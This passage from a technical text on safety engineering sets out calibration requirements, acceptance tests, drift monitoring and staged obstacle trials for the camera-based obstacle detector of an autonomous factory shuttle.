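The bound should come from the safety analysis of the whole shuttle. Suppose the analysis allows the shuttle to keep its speed towards an obstacle in at most 1 in 1,000 cases where the camera component reports a clear path with at least 0.99 confidence. Joint tests have shown that the scanner detects at least 90% of the obstacles the camera misses in these cases. The camera may then be wrong in up to 1% of them, the error rate implied by a confidence of 0.99. If the scanner detected only half of the missed obstacles, the bound would be 0.2%, and the monitor would need a threshold of about 0.998.

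The supplier has to demonstrate the bound with 95% confidence. One way is to test 1,000 independent outputs with a score of at least 0.99 in each of the four conditions and allow at most four errors per condition. A component with a real error rate of 1% would pass such a test only 2.9% of the time. But a component with a real rate of 0.2% would fail each test 5% of the time and pass all four about 80% of the time, so the supplier has to aim for an error rate well below the limit.

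Finally, the requirement has to state what happens if the component gets worse in operation. The complete version could read as follows:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Consumer | This requirement applies to every "path clear" output with a confidence of 0.99 or more, on which the speed monitor acts. |
| Conditions | It applies separately to dry daylight, rain, darkness and shift changes, at speeds up to 20 km/h. |
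| Direction and bound | At most 1% of these outputs shall be wrong. An output is wrong if the next 15 metres of the path contain an object taller than 10 cm. |
| Statistical confidence | The supplier shall demonstrate this bound with 95% confidence in each condition. |
| Evidence | The supplier shall test 1,000 of these outputs per condition, each from a separate approach, with at most four errors. The test shall use the delivered software version and no data from training or recalibration. |
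| Availability | The component shall give a confidence of 0.99 or more in at least 90% of the cases in which the path is clear. |
| Drift | If more than six of the latest 1,000 of these outputs in any condition prove wrong, the shuttle shall drive at walking pace in that condition until the supplier has corrected the component and repeated the test. |

The drift limit is higher than the four errors allowed in the acceptance test because the monitor repeats its check throughout operation and would otherwise raise too many false alarms. A component with an error rate of 0.2% exceeds the drift limit in about 0.5% of separate blocks of 1,000 outputs. This rises to 87% of blocks at an error rate of 1%, and to almost all blocks at 2%.

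### Detecting drift without labels

The drift rule only works if the shuttle can detect which outputs were wrong. It drives along the path a few seconds after each output, so the scanner can check at close range whether an obstacle was there. This check is imperfect, because people may have walked away by then. It is also slow, because if the shuttle makes 50 suitable approaches a day in the rain, collecting 1,000 of them takes 20 rainy days.

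Counting low-confidence outputs, the early-warning indicator from UL 4600, is faster and needs no labels. But it can fail if the component becomes overconfident when conditions change, as Lehmann and colleagues' satellite image classifiers did on cloudy images. The shuttle therefore also needs a check of the input, such as the image reconstruction error that Mao and colleagues used for their racing car.

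Herd and Heinemann studied how operating evidence should change an assessor's confidence in a safety claim. They express this confidence as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. After r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is the remaining 2/(r + s + 2). Their example network detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and Heinemann then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

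Adding new results to the old ones would make the assessment react too slowly. For example, ten failures in a row would lower the estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Their method therefore increases belief gradually while the indicator stays within its limit, but moves belief to disbelief immediately after a violation. They chose this rule over an ordinary Bayesian update because they consider a quick response more important for safety.

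The demonstration of the method used a driving simulator, which supplied the true positions of the cones. A frame counted as a violation if the network missed too large a share of the nearby cones. A real car has no true positions to reveal which cones the network missed, so it would need a different indicator. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames provide independent evidence, which is doubtful when the same roadworks stay in view.

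### Whether meeting the requirement makes the system safer

Burton and Herd question the link between measured properties and safety. Engineers often cannot directly observe whether a component meets its safety guarantees, so they measure properties they believe are related, such as robustness or prediction certainty. A narrow confidence interval shows that a measurement is precise, but not that the property matters for safety. Burton and Herd therefore also ask whether the evidence is complete and whether engineers understand the system well enough to interpret it.

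A team that sets a general limit such as "ECE shall be below 0.02" could measure ECE precisely without knowing how many collisions an ECE of 0.02 would cause. Burton and Herd recommend a systematic analysis of how errors lead to hazards, restrictions on where the system operates, and further evidence from operation. If the evidence remains too weak, the team may have to change the requirements or add redundant components.

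The shuttle's requirement is more closely linked to safety because it counts the errors that the monitor would let through. But it still depends on the claim that the scanner detects 90% of the obstacles the camera misses. Engineers could test the link in a simulator by making more of the high-confidence outputs wrong. If raising the error rate from 1% to 5% did not cause more near-collisions, something other than the camera's calibration would be protecting people in the simulated situations. The team would have to identify it before deciding whether to keep or relax the requirement.

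A second objection is that a test of averages can miss a single serious hazard. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system that is overconfident about people in bright clothes but meets its overall quality requirements. Suppose a worker on the factory site stands in the path in a bright yellow suit in one of every 1,000 cases, and the camera component reports a clear path with high confidence in every one of those cases. If it makes no other errors, it will still pass the test in any one condition more than 99% of the time.

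Sicking and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately on safety-critical scenes, because errors might cancel out if all scenes were measured together. For the shuttle, the engineer can add a staged test in which an obstacle is always present. For example, the supplier could place people and objects in the path in 299 independent trials, varying clothing, posture and lighting. To pass, the component would have to keep its confidence in any "path clear" output below 0.99 in every trial. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the component misses at most 1% of such obstacles at the monitor's threshold.

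The staged test only partly answers the objection, because the 1% limit applies to the mix of obstacles in the trials. The test would reveal the problem with the yellow suit only if the trials included one. Safety analysts therefore still have to look for individual hazards, and the shuttle still needs the scanner.

The staged test also helps catch components that are calibrated but uninformative, like the version of detector B that always reported 0.951. On a quiet site where an obstacle blocks the path in two of every 1,000 cases, a component could ignore the image and always report a clear path with a confidence of 0.998. It would be perfectly calibrated and would pass each of the four tests about 95% of the time. It would also meet the availability requirement, because it would never slow the shuttle, but it would fail the first staged trial.

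But the staged test cannot replace the calibration requirement. Suppose a different component misses exactly 1% of obstacles and gives high confidence to 90% of clear paths. During a busy shift change, people block the path in half of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the component then reports a clear path with high confidence correctly in 450 cases and wrongly in five. About 1.1% of these outputs are wrong, so the component meets the limit on missed obstacles but violates the limit on overconfidence. To meet both, its confidence must account for how often people are in the path.
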